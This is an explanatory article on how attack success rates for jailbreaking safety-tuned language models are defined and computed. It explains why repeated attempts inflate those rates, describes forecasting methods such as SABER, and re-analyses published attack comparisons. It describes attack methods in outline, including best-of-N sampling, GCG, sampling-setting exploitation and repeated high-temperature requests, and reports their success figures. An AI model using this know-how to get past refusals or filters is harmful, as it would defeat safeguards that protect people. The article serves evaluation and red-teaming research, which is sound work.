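# Search effort and the measured vulnerability of safety-tuned language models

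## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a language model to comply. It is the usual measure of how vulnerable a model is to misuse. An evaluator takes a list of requests the model should refuse, sends prompts designed to make it comply, and records for each request whether any prompt worked. The resulting percentage depends on the model, but also on how many prompts the evaluator sent, how the evaluator chose them and what counted as compliance. Readers often cannot recover those details. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that papers frequently define the rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the code they release.

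### The parts of a test

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text but doesn't teach it to refuse requests. Developers then train it further to refuse harmful ones, and a model with this extra training is called a safety-tuned model. The training makes attacks succeed much less often but doesn't stop them entirely. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, ran three attacks on successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly released model with eight billion parameters. Before any tuning, each attack succeeded on every request within ten attempts. After the first round of tuning, the attacks succeeded on between 31% and 50% of requests.

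Many products add other defences to the tuned model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that combine a safety-trained model with input and output filters, and notes that attackers still succeed at a high rate. An evaluator who tests such a product from outside measures the model and its filters together.

In practice, a harmful request is whatever the evaluator has put on the list, and a request for help with a phishing website is a typical entry. The lists are short. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy. Some entries do not belong on the lists. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "political activities" prompts from an earlier study against OpenAI's usage policy, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two prompts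 that any model could properly answer. Answering those two still raises a model's measured vulnerability.

A response can also be safe without containing a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, that rewards safe partial answers and redirections where older training would have produced a flat refusal. A person or program, called the judge, therefore has to decide whether each response counts as a successful attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of program: one that looks for stock refusal phrases and marks a success when it finds none, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a second language model that follows written scoring instructions.

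A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-tuned model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. An attempt, or target call, is one prompt sent to the tested model and one response received. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts each separately generated response as one call, even when a company's interface returns several in a batch. An evaluator can spend attempts on repeating the same prompt, on random variations of it, or on new prompts based on the last refusal. Prompt selection means choosing, at test time, which candidate prompt to try next on a model whose weights stay fixed. Cost-aware search is prompt selection that weighs the expected chance of success against the cost of the attempt.

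The search budget is the limit on the attempts, money, working hours or computation that the evaluator may use per request. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), a unit that does not depend on the hardware. The different kinds of budget are hard to convert into one another. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' accounting, one step of an attack that wraps the request in a ready-made template takes one run of the target model and one of the judge. One step of a gradient-based attack, which uses the model's internals to adjust a string of characters, evaluates 128 candidate strings before it produces a single response for the judge.

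### From responses to a percentage

The name suggests a share of attacks. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the figure is really a share of goals, that is, of harmful requests, and a request often counts as a success if at least one attempt on it succeeded. Writing k for the number of attempts allowed per request gives

ASR@k = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where n is the number of requests, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge accepted at least one of the first k responses to request i and 0 if it accepted none. With k = 1 this is the one-attempt rate, ASR@1. Papers write the limit variously as N, B, K or λ, and many omit it. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, usually mean ASR@1 when they write ASR without a suffix, whereas Nguyen and colleagues give the at-least-one-success version as a common definition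 of the same three letters.

Suppose an evaluator sends three harmful requests to a model, makes five attempts on each, and gets these verdicts from the judge:

| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 | Any success in five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | success | failure | success | success | yes |
| B | failure | failure | failure | success | failure | yes |
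| C | failure | failure | failure | failure | failure | no |

Only request A succeeds on the first attempt, so the observed one-attempt rate is 1/3, or 33%. That estimate is fragile, because using only the attempt in the third column would have given 0%, and using only the fourth would have given 67%. Averaging over all fifteen responses, five of which are successes, gives a steadier estimate of the same quantity, again 33%. ASR@3 is also 33%, but ASR@5 is 2/3, or 67%, because requests A and B each have at least one success in five attempts.

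The 67% doesn't show how reliably each request succeeded. Request A succeeded on four of five tries and request B on only one, yet each adds one to the count. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, raise the same objection about prompts, since one that works once in ten tries scores as well as one that works every time. The 67% also doesn't show how long the search took. For this, He and colleagues report the average number of target calls, counting the whole budget for a request that never succeeds. Here the evaluator could have stopped after one call on A and four on B, and would have used all five on C, for an average of 3.3.

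An attack success rate measured at a fixed number of attempts can hide large differences between models, as an example from Ehghaghi and colleagues shows. An evaluator asks two models to write a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth attempt. Both have a success rate of 100% within ten attempts (ASR@10), so they look equally unsafe. Plotting ASR@k against k would separate them, because at any k below ten the first scores 100% and the second 0%. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) attributes the problem to the formula, which counts every success as one whether it took a single query or the entire budget. It proposes a score that discounts each success according to the number of steps it needed.

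Statistics of this kind also reach policymakers. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* reported that prompt injection attacks, which feed a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards, succeed about half the time when the attacker has ten tries. This figure is an ASR@10, though the update does not use that term, and it does not show whether the typical success came on the first try or the tenth.

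### Three questions behind one number

People consult a success rate for at least three different reasons, and the amount of search that suits one of them can spoil another.

Sometimes the question is whether any prompt can make the model fail. One genuine success is enough to show that such a prompt exists, but no number of refusals can rule it out, because some prompts always remain untried. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, has often served this purpose. Chouldechova and colleagues call it a kind of "existence proof", valuable for finding problems even when nobody counts anything. The success rate hardly matters here, and a success counts however long the search took. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is one prompt construction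 that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most".

A developer comparing two versions of a model usually wants to know how often each one fails on a given distribution of prompts, so someone has to specify that distribution. Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators to state which responses count as failures, what population of requests they have in mind, and what conditions the attacker works under, including the attacker's resources. Together with the rule for combining attempts, these choices determine the estimand, the quantity that the reported number is meant to estimate. Without a defined estimand, a percentage describes only the particular prompts sent on a particular occasion.

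The MLCommons benchmark is close to a pure measure of frequency. Maple and colleagues sent eight open-weight models the same requests twice, once as written and once after applying known jailbreak techniques from a fixed set. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Because the requests and scoring rules stayed the same, the increase of about 7.6 percentage points is due to the attacks, or at least to how models and judges reacted to them. However, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Those models may be robust, but they may also have failed to understand the disguised requests, or refused prompts that looked like jailbreaks regardless of their content. The success rate also depends on which version of an attack is used, and *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) calls a single rate incomplete unless the evaluator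 also reports how success varies across versions.

An evaluator who searches for a successful attack by writing each prompt after reading the last refusal is no longer sampling from a distribution fixed in advance. The resulting rate is still a valid frequency, but it measures how often that search procedure succeeds on that list of requests. It is a poor estimate of how often the model would fail on harmful prompts from users who ask only once.

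The effort needed to find a failure also matters. Computer security has long rated systems by their work factor, the effort an adversary must spend to break in, and Ehghaghi and colleagues want to rate language models the same way. They argue that a defender need not make a model unbreakable, provided that breaking it takes realistic attackers more effort than the result is worth to them. Systems that can all be broken may still differ greatly in the effort required. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in both. The attacks performed similarly once found, but one system took about 40 times as much expert effort to break. AISI adds that compliance may not indicate risk, since the information could be inaccurate or unusable by a novice. An evaluator can also express the effort as a monetary cost, as the nonprofit FAR.AI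 does in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

ASR@k is the share of requests for which k attempts were enough, so it reflects both how often attacks succeed and how much effort they take. It gives only one point on the curve of success rate against number of attempts.

### What it means for search to "inflate" vulnerability

The complaint that heavy search inflates a model's measured vulnerability can mean several things, and some of them are hardly complaints.

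More search finds more real failures. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the small open model Llama 2-7B answered 50 harmful requests once each, with no jailbreak applied, and none of the three judges recorded a success. The researchers then sent the same 50 requests, unchanged, 100 times each. They left the model's sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, at their software's default. According to the language-model judge, half of the requests had at least one success, while an informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%. The model had a small chance of complying on each attempt, so repeating a request made at least one success more likely.

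The larger number describes the risk from anyone who can ask a hundred times, so it would be odd to call that increase an error. Feng and colleagues argue that the one-attempt test is misleading because attackers can automate thousands of attempts, so the test understates the risk. The larger number is misleading only when a reader takes it for the chance that a single request succeeds.

Unequal budgets also make attack success rates incomparable. If two evaluators scored the fifteen responses in the table above, and one reported ASR@1 and the other ASR@5, both as "attack success rate", a reader would conclude that the second had tested a model twice as vulnerable or used an attack twice as good. That conclusion would be false even though every success counted was genuine. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the mistake to judging a new medical treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate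 with the three-year rate under standard care. They suggest that no doctor would accept this comparison, and a larger sample would not fix it, because the two rates estimate different things. According to He and colleagues, a final rate reached under unequal budgets conflates how good an attack is with how much access to the model it had.

Search adds false successes only when it accumulates scoring errors and chance results. Each further attempt gives the judge another chance to err, and under the at-least-one rule a single error is enough to count a refused request as a success. In the repeated-request experiment, the success rate was 100% under the phrase-matching judge and 50% under the language-model judge, and some responses were incoherent texts that merely contained words from the request. Chance can also produce false successes when the model and the judge both behave randomly, since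 a prompt can pass once and fail on every later try. If the one passing response was harmful, the model did fail on that occasion, but it is wrong to list the prompt as a working jailbreak. If the response was borderline and the judge's verdict on it merely varied between runs, the model may not have failed at all.

Giving every attack the same number of attempts does not remove the judge's errors. Some attacks make a model produce garbled or irrelevant output that a judge is prone to misread, so the same judge can record quite different numbers of false successes for two attacks with a hundred attempts each.

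## How repeated attempts raise the rate: the probability theory

Elementary probability is enough to calculate how much repeated attempts raise the chance of success on a single request. For a list of requests, the increase also depends on how much the requests differ in difficulty, which the success rate on one attempt does not show.

### One request

Suppose each attempt on a certain harmful request succeeds with probability p. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, meaning that a refusal on one attempt makes a refusal on the next neither more nor less likely. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)(1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attack succeeds within k attempts unless every one of them fails, so

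chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 2%, the chance of at least one success is 18% in ten attempts and 87% in a hundred, and it passes one half at the 35th attempt. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks by the same factor with each further attempt, so it declines exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derived the same formula and found this exponential decline for individual requests in recorded attacks on versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3.

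### Equal averages, different curves

The rate for a whole list is the average of these chances:

ASR@k = average over all requests of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

where pᵢ is the chance per attempt on request i. ASR@1 is just the average of the pᵢ, and very different lists can share an average. Here are three with an ASR@1 of 2%:

| Chance of success per attempt | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
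| 2% on every request | 2% | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| 4% on half the requests, zero on the rest | 2% | 17% | 49% | 50% |
| 100% on 2% of the requests, zero on the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Lists of requests with the same average success rate per attempt get the same score on a one-attempt test, but their scores can differ after repeated attempts. If every request has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, a hundred attempts raise the rate to 87%. If 2% of the requests always succeed and the others never do, the rate stays at 2%. For any given average, ASR@k (the share of requests that succeed at least once in k attempts) is highest when all requests are equally difficult. When difficulty varies, more of the successes are repeats on the same requests, which don't raise ASR@k.

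Real models show the same effect. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at a range of sampling temperatures. The average one-attempt success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but individual prompts' chances of success became far more varied as the temperature rose. We would expect this if a model at low temperature nearly repeats itself, so that a given prompt works almost always or almost never. Trying each prompt once would show little difference between most of these settings, although repeated attempts raise the success rate much more at some of them than at others.

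A reader also can't work out the chance per attempt from ASR@k, as Nguyen and colleagues point out about their repeated-request experiment. Their language-model judge recorded a 50% success rate after a hundred attempts. That rate could come from a chance of about 0.7% per attempt on every request, or from a chance of 5% on half of the requests and zero on the other half. A thousand attempts would succeed on nearly all requests in the first case but leave the rate at about 50% in the second.

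### From exponential curves to a power law

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests, and sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each to several leading models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once without alterations, 41% with 100 altered versions, and 78% with 10,000. The requests could not all have been equally difficult, because a chance per attempt that gives 41% after 100 attempts would give practically 100% after 10,000.

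The researchers found that the curves roughly followed a power law, in which −log(ASR@k) is proportional to k^(−b) for some constant b. When the success rate is high, −log(ASR@k) is close to the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. To halve that share under a power law, the attacker has to multiply the number of attempts by a fixed factor, so each halving takes more additional attempts than the last, whereas under exponential decline each halving would take the same number.

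Schaeffer and colleagues traced the power law to the mixture of easy and hard requests, although the failure rate for any single request falls exponentially. A list might contain four equal groups of requests, with success chances of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per attempt. The formula gives an ASR@10 of 19%, an ASR@100 of 43%, an ASR@1,000 of 68% and an ASR@10,000 of 91%. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds roughly the same number of points, because the extra attempts succeed on nearly all the requests left in one group and many of those in the next. The failure rate within each group falls exponentially, but the average across the four groups falls much more slowly.

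The average follows an exact power law only if the hard requests are present in particular proportions. After k attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with a chance of success per attempt below about 1/k. If the share of requests with a chance below x is proportional to x^b when x is small, the share that has not succeeded after k attempts is proportional to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this condition is sufficient and, with mild technical assumptions, necessary. It also explains an exception in the data of Hughes and colleagues, where the rate for Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues noted that every request had succeeded within the attempts allowed, so the list contained no tail of extremely hard requests for that model.

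### The SABER forecast

If the distribution of difficulty determines the curve, an evaluator can estimate the distribution from a few attempts and calculate the rest of the curve. Feng and colleagues used this idea to build SABER (scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk), a forecasting method. "Best-of-N" means making N attempts and counting the set as a success if any attempt succeeds.

SABER begins with an assumption about how the chances pᵢ vary across requests, namely that they follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with a density proportional to

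p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

The average chance is α/(α + β). Near zero, the density is roughly proportional to p^(α−1), so a small α means that many requests are very hard, with a chance close to zero.

Averaging (1 − p)^k over this distribution gives the expected share of requests that survive k attempts. The exact answer is a ratio of gamma functions (Γ, which extends factorials to fractional numbers), and for large k it simplifies to a power law:

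ASR@k ≈ 1 − C k^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

Feng and colleagues show that, for the values of α and β they usually encountered, the simplification introduces an error of at most about one percentage point when k is 20 or more.

To estimate α and β, the evaluator makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes, and finds the values that make those counts most probable. If all n attempts at a request fail, its estimated chance of success per attempt is α/(α + β + n), which is small but not zero. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the estimate is 9% before any attempt and about 0.4% after 100 failures. In simulations with those values and 159 requests, 50 attempts per request gave estimates of α and β nearly as precise as 1,000 did.

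The last step avoids the constant C, which depends on β as well. The evaluator already has a measured value of ASR@n. Dividing the law at k attempts by the law at n attempts makes C cancel, which leaves what Feng and colleagues call the anchored forecast:

ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/k)^α

Suppose 60% of requests have succeeded within 100 attempts and the estimate of α is 0.4. The forecast for 1,000 attempts multiplies the remaining 40% by (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 0.40. That leaves 16% of requests unsuccessful, so the forecast success rate is 84%. The rate at 1,000 attempts would be above 99.9% if all the requests were equally difficult, and would stay at 60% if the remaining 40% could never succeed.

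A larger α means faster growth. With α = 0.8, the same starting point gives 94% instead of 84%. Feng and colleagues write the opposite in a passage on how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target rate, but their own formula contradicts them. In the worked case, the formula gives about 18,000 attempts to reach 95% when α is 0.4 and about 1,350 when α is 0.8.

Because α differs between attacks, the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random alteration of the text had a lower success rate after one attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial additions to a request. By 15 attempts, random alteration had the higher rate. At 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, against 75% for ADV-LLM, according to the same judge. The fitted values of α were 0.37 for random alteration and 0.16 for ADV-LLM.

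### How well the forecast did

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the 159 HarmBench requests using three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two judges, for a total of twelve combinations. They made 10,000 attempts per request in each combination to establish the true ASR@1,000. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request, forecast ASR@1,000 from that sample alone, and repeated this five times. The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a naive estimate.

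The naive estimate uses each request's observed success rate as its true chance of success per attempt, p, in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is inaccurate for hard requests. A request with a 0.2% chance per attempt has an 82% probability of showing no success in 100 tries, in which case the naive estimate is zero for any k. In 1,000 tries, the same request would succeed at least once with a probability of 86%.

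The average error slightly overstates SABER's accuracy, because in six of the twelve combinations the true rate was above 97%, which made it easier to forecast. In the other six, SABER's average error was still only about 2.5 points, compared with about 17 for the naive estimate. SABER's largest error was a forecast of 83% where the true rate was 89%. Using fewer requests made the forecasts somewhat less accurate, with an average error of 2.1 points for 80 requests and 2.9 for 40.

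A naive estimate is also easy to beat. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already fitted a Beta distribution to counts of successes in this way. On one list of harmful requests and two sets of mathematics and programming problems, their method forecast more accurately than the one Hughes and colleagues had used, which fits a straight line to the growth curve on logarithmic scales. The straight lines often predicted success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues explain that the points along the curve all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated. They add that a line fitted to small numbers of attempts may follow a component of the curve that later fades out. Hughes and colleagues' own forecasts missed by 4.6 percentage points on average when extrapolating from 1,000 attempts to as many as 10,000,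 and were consistently too low for models whose final rate was high.

The Beta distribution is convenient, but the data do not always follow it. In Feng and colleagues' statistical checks, it fitted nine of the twelve combinations acceptably and one marginally, and failed to fit two. The poor fits had too many requests with a chance near zero or near one. SABER's remaining errors also tend to be underestimates of the rate, and Feng and colleagues do not know why.

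### Power law or exponential growth

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that power-law growth is only one of two regimes. When they sent harmful requests without adversarial text, the share of requests holding out fell as a power law. When they added adversarial text, it could fall much faster, in proportion to

k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

The exponent ν has the same role as α in SABER, and μ adds an exponential decline. If μ is zero, the formula reduces to a power law.

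The value of μ depends on the hardest requests. If some requests have a chance of success per attempt arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero, and there are always harder requests left to slow the rise in the average success rate. If even the hardest request has some minimum chance of success per attempt, μ is above zero and roughly equal to that minimum. In the worked case above, a minimum of 0.1% would raise the forecast for 1,000 attempts from 84% to about 94%, and a minimum of 1% would raise it to practically 100%.

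Halder and colleagues relate the regime to how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. When they added adversarial text, the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed clearly from the power law, while a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to it. A forecast that assumes a power law would therefore be most likely to understate the risk for a weak model facing a strong attack.

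Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed exponent and the explanation of the exponential regime. He attacked two open Qwen2.5 models, with three and seven billion parameters, using 400 harmful requests and 10,000 random variations of each. The exponent did not settle, and for the smaller model it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Biroli explains the drift by replacing the Beta distribution with one in which the logarithm of a request's chance of success has a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than under any power law, so growth speeds up relative to a power law as attempts accumulate. A rising exponent could also help explain why power-law forecasts tend to be too low.

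Biroli argues that a short list of requests can create the exponential regime. Once the attempts have broken nearly every other request, the average follows the hardest one, which declines exponentially, as each request does individually. He tested this by drawing random subsets of his 400 requests. The exponential decline began later for larger subsets, which would not happen if it were a property of the model alone.

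Halder and colleagues' comparison of attacked and unattacked requests does not show which explanation is right. A stronger attack raises the chance of success on the hardest request in the list, so the exponential phase would start earlier under either explanation. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to lengthen the list and check whether the start of the exponential phase moves.

The choice of distribution matters for forecasts far beyond the data. Biroli fitted his model and SABER's Beta distribution to the first hundred variations and extrapolated both to 10,000. His model misjudged the share of requests for which every attempt had failed by a typical factor of 1.2, and the Beta distribution by a factor of 1.7 for the smaller Qwen model and 1.9 for the larger. On the smaller model, though, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Their accuracy differed only where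 the expected share was below one in a thousand, which is less than one request on a list of 400 and would hardly affect a reported success rate. Biroli's long runs also cover only two fairly small models, and most of his variations alter the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside user cannot do. His evidence is a good reason to distrust a fixed exponent over several orders of magnitude, but a weaker reason to reject SABER for the tenfold extrapolation on which Feng and colleagues tested it.

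### Where the assumptions break down

All of these laws assume that the attempts are independent, and an evaluator can violate that assumption without noticing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that one of their attacks had sent the same prompt a hundred times to a model running at temperature zero. The responses differed only because of small irregularities in how the software processed them in batches, so the hundred attempts were effectively one. The researchers raised the temperature and reran the whole experiment. They recommend routinely counting the distinct responses per request, but caution that a working filter that always returns the same refusal will also produce identical responses. Hughes and colleagues likewise saw little gain from repeating unaltered text requests 500 times at temperature zero.

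Attempts can also be partly dependent, since several responses to one variation of a prompt all depend on how effective that variation is. Biroli proves that, for the same total number of attempts, sampling many responses to one variation never succeeds more often on average than sampling one response to each of many variations. An ASR@100 from ten variations sampled ten times each therefore measures a different search from an ASR@100 from a hundred variations sampled once each.

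Attackers who learn from refusals break the assumption in a different way. The chance of success is then no longer a constant p, and the formula becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

where each p is the chance on that attempt given everything that came before. If each refusal helps the attacker write a better prompt, the chances rise and a forecast from early attempts will be too low. If the attacker keeps returning to a failed idea, they fall and the forecast will be too high. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such history-dependent attacks from their method, and Biroli excludes them from his.

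A fitted curve also holds only while the attack and the model stay the same. Feng and colleagues treat α and β as properties of one combination of attack, model, judge and list of requests, and across their twelve combinations α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. But an attacker can change methods partway through. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random alterations with another known technique, the attack reached a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 274 attempts instead of about 6,000. A curve fitted to the random alterations alone could not have predicted this. A developer who updates the model or its filters also invalidates the old curve, but in the defender's favour.

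The basic formula also assumes that the attacker can make all k attempts, but providers can close accounts that send many harmful requests. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failed attempt carries a 2% risk that the provider closes the account. An attacker with unlimited attempts would be certain to succeed eventually, but one with a single account has only a 34% chance of succeeding before losing it. Opening new accounts allows more attempts but takes extra effort that ASR@k leaves out.

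The Beta distribution implies that every request will succeed if the attacker keeps trying, because it assigns no request a success probability of exactly zero. But a hard filter could block some requests every time. Feng and colleagues describe an extension for this case, in which a share π of the requests is unbreakable and the success rate levels off at 1 − π. In the worked case, if a fifth of the requests were unbreakable and the rest followed the law with α = 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts would drop from 84% to 72%. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, which measures effort in computation, also proposes a curve that levels off, a saturating exponential.

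Testing cannot establish that a request is unbreakable. In Biroli's long run on the smaller Qwen model, 39 of the 400 requests never produced a response that both of his judges flagged as unsafe. But even 10,000 failures in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success chance of up to about 0.03% per attempt, which would matter to an attacker who can make 100,000 attempts. Judge errors can also hide a ceiling by making even an unbreakable request appear to have some chance of success.

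## Re-analyses of published comparisons

Researchers who propose a new attack usually report that it succeeds more often than older attacks. If the new attack had many attempts per request and the older ones had only one, the extra attempts alone could explain the difference. Chouldechova and colleagues examined this problem in a NeurIPS 2025 position paper and reran parts of two published studies to see how much of the reported advantage came from repetition.

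### What a success rate is evidence for

Their argument starts with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on standard care. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, so doctors who conclude that the treatment would help other patients are making an inference about a larger population. If they call it the better treatment, they are also assuming that three-year survival is the right measure, regardless of side effects or cost. Comparing a two-year survival rate for one treatment with a three-year rate for the other would undermine the comparison, because everyone who is alive after three years was also alive after two.

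A success rate describes how an attack performed on one list of requests, but readers usually want to know how vulnerable the model is or how good the attack is. The estimand has to fit that question, and it depends on the requests, the success criterion, the attacker's conditions and the rule for combining attempts. Changing only that rule changes the estimand. For the same attack on the same model, ASR@1 estimates the probability that a single response succeeds, while ASR@k estimates the probability that at least one of k responses succeeds, which is always at least as high.

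Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the two estimands would support the conclusion. The second, measurement validity, is that each observed rate accurately measures its estimand. This requires requests that are in fact harmful and a judge that applies the intended criterion. A precisely defined estimand can still fail the first condition. An evaluator could define unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it without error, but the rates would have nothing to do with safety.

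Using the same procedure twice does not guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer trains a new version of a model on a benchmark's questions, the new version's score on that benchmark no longer measures what the old version's score did. A valid comparison also sometimes needs different procedures. For example, to assess toxic speech from a system used in Canada, an evaluator would need separate English and French tests that use the same definition of toxic speech.

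### 392 responses against one

The main case study is a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues that introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. The attack leaves the request unchanged and varies only the sampling settings, which control how the model picks each next word. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% on the safety-tuned version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, compared with 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an established attack that uses gradients to optimise a string added to the request. They concluded that their method was more effective.

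The description of the experiment shows how differently the two attacks worked:

| | GCG | Generation Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Request | altered in 500 optimisation steps | unaltered |
| Sampling settings | 1 | 49 |
| Responses per request | 1 | 392 |
| Reported success rate | 31% | 89% |

For Generation Exploitation, Huang and colleagues collected eight responses to each request under each of the 49 settings. A scoring program picked the response that looked most harmful, and the judge evaluated that one. For GCG, they collected one response to the string from the last step. They did not evaluate the strings from the 499 earlier steps, any of which might have worked.

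The 31% is therefore an ASR@1, and the 89% is close to an ASR@392. A true ASR@392 would be slightly higher, because the scoring program can pick a response that the judge rejects when the judge would have accepted another. Chouldechova and colleagues found in their own experiments that this lowered the rate only modestly. By the formula for repeated attempts, a request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses. If all requests were equally difficult, a chance of about 0.6% per response would produce the reported 89%.

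They suggest that a fairer test would take 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produces along the way, collect a response to each, and count a request as a success if any of them works. They do not report running this test, but *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that comes close. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, judged the result of every step, and counted a request as a success once any step had succeeded. The success rate reached 91% within 250 steps. The model was smaller and the requests were different, so the 91% cannot simply replace the 31%, but it does suggest that much of GCG's apparent weakness came from testing only its final string.

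### Different settings or more responses

Huang and colleagues also claimed that some sampling settings make a model more vulnerable than others. An attack that tries 49 settings and keeps the best of 392 responses cannot show this, because it would score well even if the settings made no difference. To separate the effect of the settings from that of repeated sampling, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of the original 100 requests under each of the 49 settings, or about 240,000 responses per model. They could then calculate ASR@1 and ASR@49 for each setting.

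On the 13-billion-parameter model, ASR@1 stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. ASR@49 rose as the settings made word choice more random. Higher temperatures gave some requests a small chance of success per attempt where they had almost none before, and 49 attempts were often enough to produce a success. Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that the gain came from combining varied output with many responses, rather than from the settings themselves.

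This conclusion fits the smaller, seven-billion-parameter model less well. Its ASR@1 rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings did make a single response somewhat more likely to succeed. For the larger model, the replication also allows a rough comparison of the two attacks on equal terms. Unaltered requests succeeded about 20% of the time on one attempt, below the 31% reported for GCG, although the two figures come from separate experiments.

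### Repeating the unaltered request

If repetition alone can produce a high success rate, an attack that uses many attempts should have to beat simple repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues applied this test to *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which compared 17 attacks on eight models using 160 requests. Most of the attacks that search for a prompt could make up to 50 modifications per request, while the baseline sent each request unaltered and collected one response. On the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, the baseline succeeded on 31% of requests and the best attack, LAA, on 88%.

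Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests to the same model, but collected 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. At face value, repetition accounts for 52 of the 57 percentage points between the published baseline and the best attack. Repetition also far outperformed most of the other attacks, which had published success rates below 60% on this model.

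However, the two studies used different judges, and Chouldechova and colleagues caution against comparing the 83% and the 88% directly. Chu and colleagues had GPT-4 check three conditions for each response, and its verdicts matched human labels on about 95% of a sample of 640. Chouldechova and colleagues used the classifier released by Huang and colleagues, and expected the two judges to mostly agree.

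There is some reason to doubt that expectation. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated requests to the same Llama 2 model, a classifier from Huang and colleagues' work gave a success rate of 80%, compared with 50% from the language-model judge and about 42% from a hand count. Nguyen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, and a temperature of 2.0 makes incoherent text more likely, which could mislead a classifier further. The 83% may therefore be well above the rate a careful human reader would find.

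Chu and colleagues' own results contain a comparison that avoids this problem. One of their 17 attacks was Generation Exploitation, which they ran with 50 responses per request and scored with the same GPT-4 judge as the rest. This is nearly the same as repeating the unaltered request, except that the sampling settings vary:

| Success rate in Chu and colleagues' tests | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
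|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered request, one response | 31% | 39% | 39% |
| Unaltered request, 50 responses under varied settings | 72% | 50% | 44% |
| AutoDAN, the second-best attack that alters the request | 58% | 52% | 50% |
| LAA, the best attack | 88% | 88% | 55% |
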